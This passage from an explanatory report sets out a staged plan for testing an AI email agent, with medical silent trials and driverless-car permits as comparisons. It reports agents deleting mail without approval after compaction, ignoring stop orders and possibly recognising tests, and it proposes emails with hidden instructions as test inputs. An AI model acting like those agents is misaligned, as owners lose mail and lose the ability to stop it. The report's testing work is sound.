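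The owner also marks 300 random messages as "keep", "delete" or "either", which takes about 50 minutes at ten seconds each. The owner can then score the agent's choices on the copy against these marks. Messages the owner finds hard to mark show where the instruction needs more detail.

The copy for stage 2 should have the same size and folders as the real inbox but no connection to it. It can sit on a local mail server that cannot send mail, on a machine that can reach only the model's provider. Old mail can contain passwords and login links, which an agent with an open connection could use. Before the first session, the tester should try to reach the live mailbox and an outside website from inside the environment. Anthropic's evaluators believed for months that their tests had no internet access, and this check could have shown them otherwise.

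A script compares the copy of the real mailbox before and after every session, and the tester then restores it. Real mail includes the ambiguous messages that people leave out when they make up a test inbox. It probably also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, as real conversations did in OpenAI's simulations.

Stage 3 needs more sessions because its result determines how much the agent may do later, but even the first ten can reveal a frequent failure. If an agent deletes mail after compaction in 30% of sessions, as the one in the inbox experiment did, it has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten sessions. Each session should be as long as a real one, since summaries of short sessions preserve more instructions.

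One session can test several things. The software compacts the conversation, the instruction appears in one of a dozen wordings, and the tester sends an order to stop halfway through. With 59 sessions, each wording gets at least four. The tester should send the order from the device they would use in an emergency, sometimes as the documented command and sometimes in the words a worried person would choose. The agent passes if it issues no new command after the order arrives. Adding an email with hidden instructions and another about a legal duty to keep certain records would also be useful.

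The limit of two restarts makes a lucky pass less likely. An agent that fails in 10% of sessions needs about 226 sessions on average to complete 30 in a row without a failure, so a tester who keeps restarting will eventually see a clean run. Even with the limit, an agent that keeps failing in 5% of sessions despite fixes has a 14% chance of passing stage 3 in one of three attempts.

In shadow mode, the agent reads live mail and writes its proposals to a file. The owner handles the same mail as usual without looking at the file, then compares the proposals with their own decisions. Reading the proposals first could influence the owner's choices and make the agent look better than it is. With read-only access, any attempt to delete mail fails harmlessly, but it still counts as a breach of the approval rule if the log records it.

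The pass mark for shadow mode applies only to messages the owner needs, because people judge trivial ones inconsistently. Owners can measure their own inconsistency by marking 50 of the messages again a week later. If they change their mind about three, they should not expect the agent to match more than about 94% of their choices. Proposals about the same newsletter should count as one, since an agent that handles one issue of it correctly will probably handle the next correctly too.

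An agent with a clean result in shadow mode may still make some bad proposals. If it proposes deleting 6,000 old messages and is wrong about 1% of them, the owner loses 60 messages they need. Stage 5 therefore keeps the cap, and the owner looks through the trash every week or two, well before the 30 days are up. They should also restore a few messages to check whether recovery works and how long it takes. A cap of 20 would have stopped Yue's agent after roughly one batch, since one of its commands fetched up to 20 emails at a time.

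In stage 6, the owner might double the cap after every 30 clean sessions. If the sessions from stage 3 count too, the upper bound on the expected loss rises from 1 minute a session at a cap of 20 to about 2 minutes at 80 and 3 minutes at 160. The bound rises because the cap grows faster than the number of clean sessions. An owner who will accept 2 minutes should stop at 80. The agent never gets permission to delete anything permanently, because no individual owner could feasibly run enough sessions to justify it.

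Owners should write these rules down before they start. After a month without trouble, it is tempting to skip a stage, and the experiments on trust suggest that someone who has just watched the agent succeed is a poor judge of whether to do so.

### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals test AI systems in shadow mode, which they often call a silent trial. The system makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating those patients do not see its predictions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test of a model that examined ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicted which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery.

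| Test | Kidneys | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the original data | A fifth of 1,643 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same data after a fix | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model was useless because it flagged every kidney as obstructed. This happened mainly because the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the performance. The researchers had suspected that the cause was a difference in patients, because the new patients were younger and had more obstructions on the right side. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

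The original test missed this fault because its images came from the same collection as the training images. A toy inbox has the same weakness. The researchers first looked at the differences a doctor would notice, and probably would not have thought to test the file format. Shadow mode exposed the fault without anyone having to predict it, which is its advantage over provoking failures one by one.

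Other hospitals have used silent trials before letting a system influence care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports one in which researchers reviewed the system's output afterwards and used the findings to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* places a silent stage before any clinical use because the data then reflect the real mix of cases and working conditions.

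Silent trials vary in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 that met its criteria among 891 articles. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the system's output against what was wrong with the patients. Medicine has no formal guidelines for silent trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) argues that it needs them.

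This is good evidence that silent trials find faults that earlier tests miss. To find out whether they also reduce harm to patients, researchers could compare hospitals that introduce the same system with and without a silent trial.

Agents are also harder to test in shadow mode than diagnostic models, because an agent's action changes what it sees next, while a prediction about one kidney does not change the next image. If an agent asks to move a message and the message stays where it was, the agent may try again or try something else. Shadow mode therefore suits a single list of proposals better than a long series of actions. Stages 2 and 3 test longer series on the copy, where commands take effect.

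### Staged release of driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock's calculation implies that developers cannot prove driverless cars are safe before release. California deals with this by issuing separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public service.

The permits let the state withdraw one level of access at a time. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars but let it continue less risky testing with safety drivers. The earlier stages had not prevented the accident, which involved a rare combination of events, but they had limited how many cars were on the road when it happened.

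### Cost, expiry, privacy and excessive caution

The plan may take more time and money than the agent is worth. If the owner spends ten hours marking messages, setting up the copy and comparing proposals, an agent that saves 15 minutes a session needs 40 sessions to make up for that time. The 89 sessions on the copy also cost money. If each reads 3 million tokens of mail, together they process at least 267 million, and considerably more if the software resends the conversation to the model at every step.

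For a daily task, 40 sessions may be acceptable, but for a single clear-out of old mail they would take more effort than the agent saves. In that case, the owner can give the agent read-only access, ask for a list of messages to delete and delete them personally. The agent then cannot break the approval rule, so stages 2, 3, 5 and 6 are largely unnecessary and only the quality of its suggestions needs checking. Medical researchers make a similar compromise. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials are expensive and recommends silent trials as one way to learn more before running them.

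Test results also may not hold after the model changes. Some of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study keep old models running because a new one can break an agent built around the old one. An individual may be unable to do this, and Guillemot's agent switched models in the middle of a task. Owners can reduce the work of retesting by keeping the copy and its scripts, so that repeating stage 3 takes computer time but little of theirs. The agent can return to read-only access until the new version has passed.

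The mail also changes, even if the agent stays the same. NIST (2026) recommends measuring AI systems after release, partly to detect this kind of drift. In medicine, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire models in practice, so this part of the plan is based on the least experience.

A full copy of real mail adds a second place from which the mail can leak, and it contains messages from many people who never agreed to a test. The tests also send the mail to the model's provider, although connecting the agent to the real inbox would do that anyway. An owner can encrypt the copy, delete it after testing, and check whether the provider may train on the data. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed rely on contracts that forbid such training.

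Replacing names and account numbers in a copied inbox would protect people better but make the test less realistic. If an employer or the law forbids copying, a tester could add thousands of harmless newsletters to a toy inbox. This would be enough to test for compaction, but not to test the agent's judgement about real emails.

Too strict a test can also reject useful agents. An agent that fails in 1% of sessions has only a 55% chance of passing stage 3, so the plan would initially reject nearly half of such agents. With a cap of 20 messages, each one would save its owner 15 minutes a session and lose an average of 12 seconds to failures. Doing the work by hand for another 59 daily sessions while looking for a better agent would take nearly 15 hours. A strict pass mark makes sense when failures are hard to undo, but an owner could reasonably accept fewer test sessions or tolerate one failure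 when they are easy to undo.

The comparison should also include the owner's own mistakes. People delete messages they need, and they may miss a deadline in an inbox they haven't sorted. The six agencies recommend prioritizing reversibility and containment over efficiency, which is sensible for a power grid or a ministry. A private user who has a month to recover any deleted message can reasonably give efficiency more weight.

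### Who should do the testing

The argument for having users test the agent themselves is that nobody else knows which messages matter or how the agent is set up. Pan and colleagues found that the few benchmarks built by teams in their study were hard to reuse elsewhere, because the tasks were specific to each business. *Read and Ignore* likewise leaves the pass mark to the organisation that deploys the agent. But users have only one inbox to test on and little time, and those who have already decided they want the agent may judge it leniently.

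Developers can run thousands of sessions on mailboxes of every size, and they know when they are about to change the model or the summary prompt. But they also profit from a good result, and they cannot test every combination of instructions, tools and accounts. Starace's comparison showed how much the same model's results depend on the software around it.

Independent evaluators have less to gain from a favourable result, though those who sell evaluations benefit from demand for them. Governments have begun to do some of this work. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. But its agreements with developers concern national security, and a model that passes such an evaluation may still delete mail without waiting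 for approval.

The six agencies' advice on adversarial testing and isolated test environments is mainly for developers and vendors, while their advice on phased access is for vendors and the organisations that operate agents. If the work were divided similarly for a mail agent, the developer would run stages 2 and 3 on many large mailboxes and publish the failure rate for each version, with and without compaction. An independent evaluator would repeat a sample of those runs. The user would then start with a justified estimate of the failure rate and could concentrate on the list of unacceptable outcomes, shadow mode and the cap.

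This arrangement works only if the published results cover the version and settings the user has. The user also decides what failure rate is acceptable, because a rate that is tolerable for someone with a complete backup can be unacceptable for someone whose inbox holds the only copy of their records.
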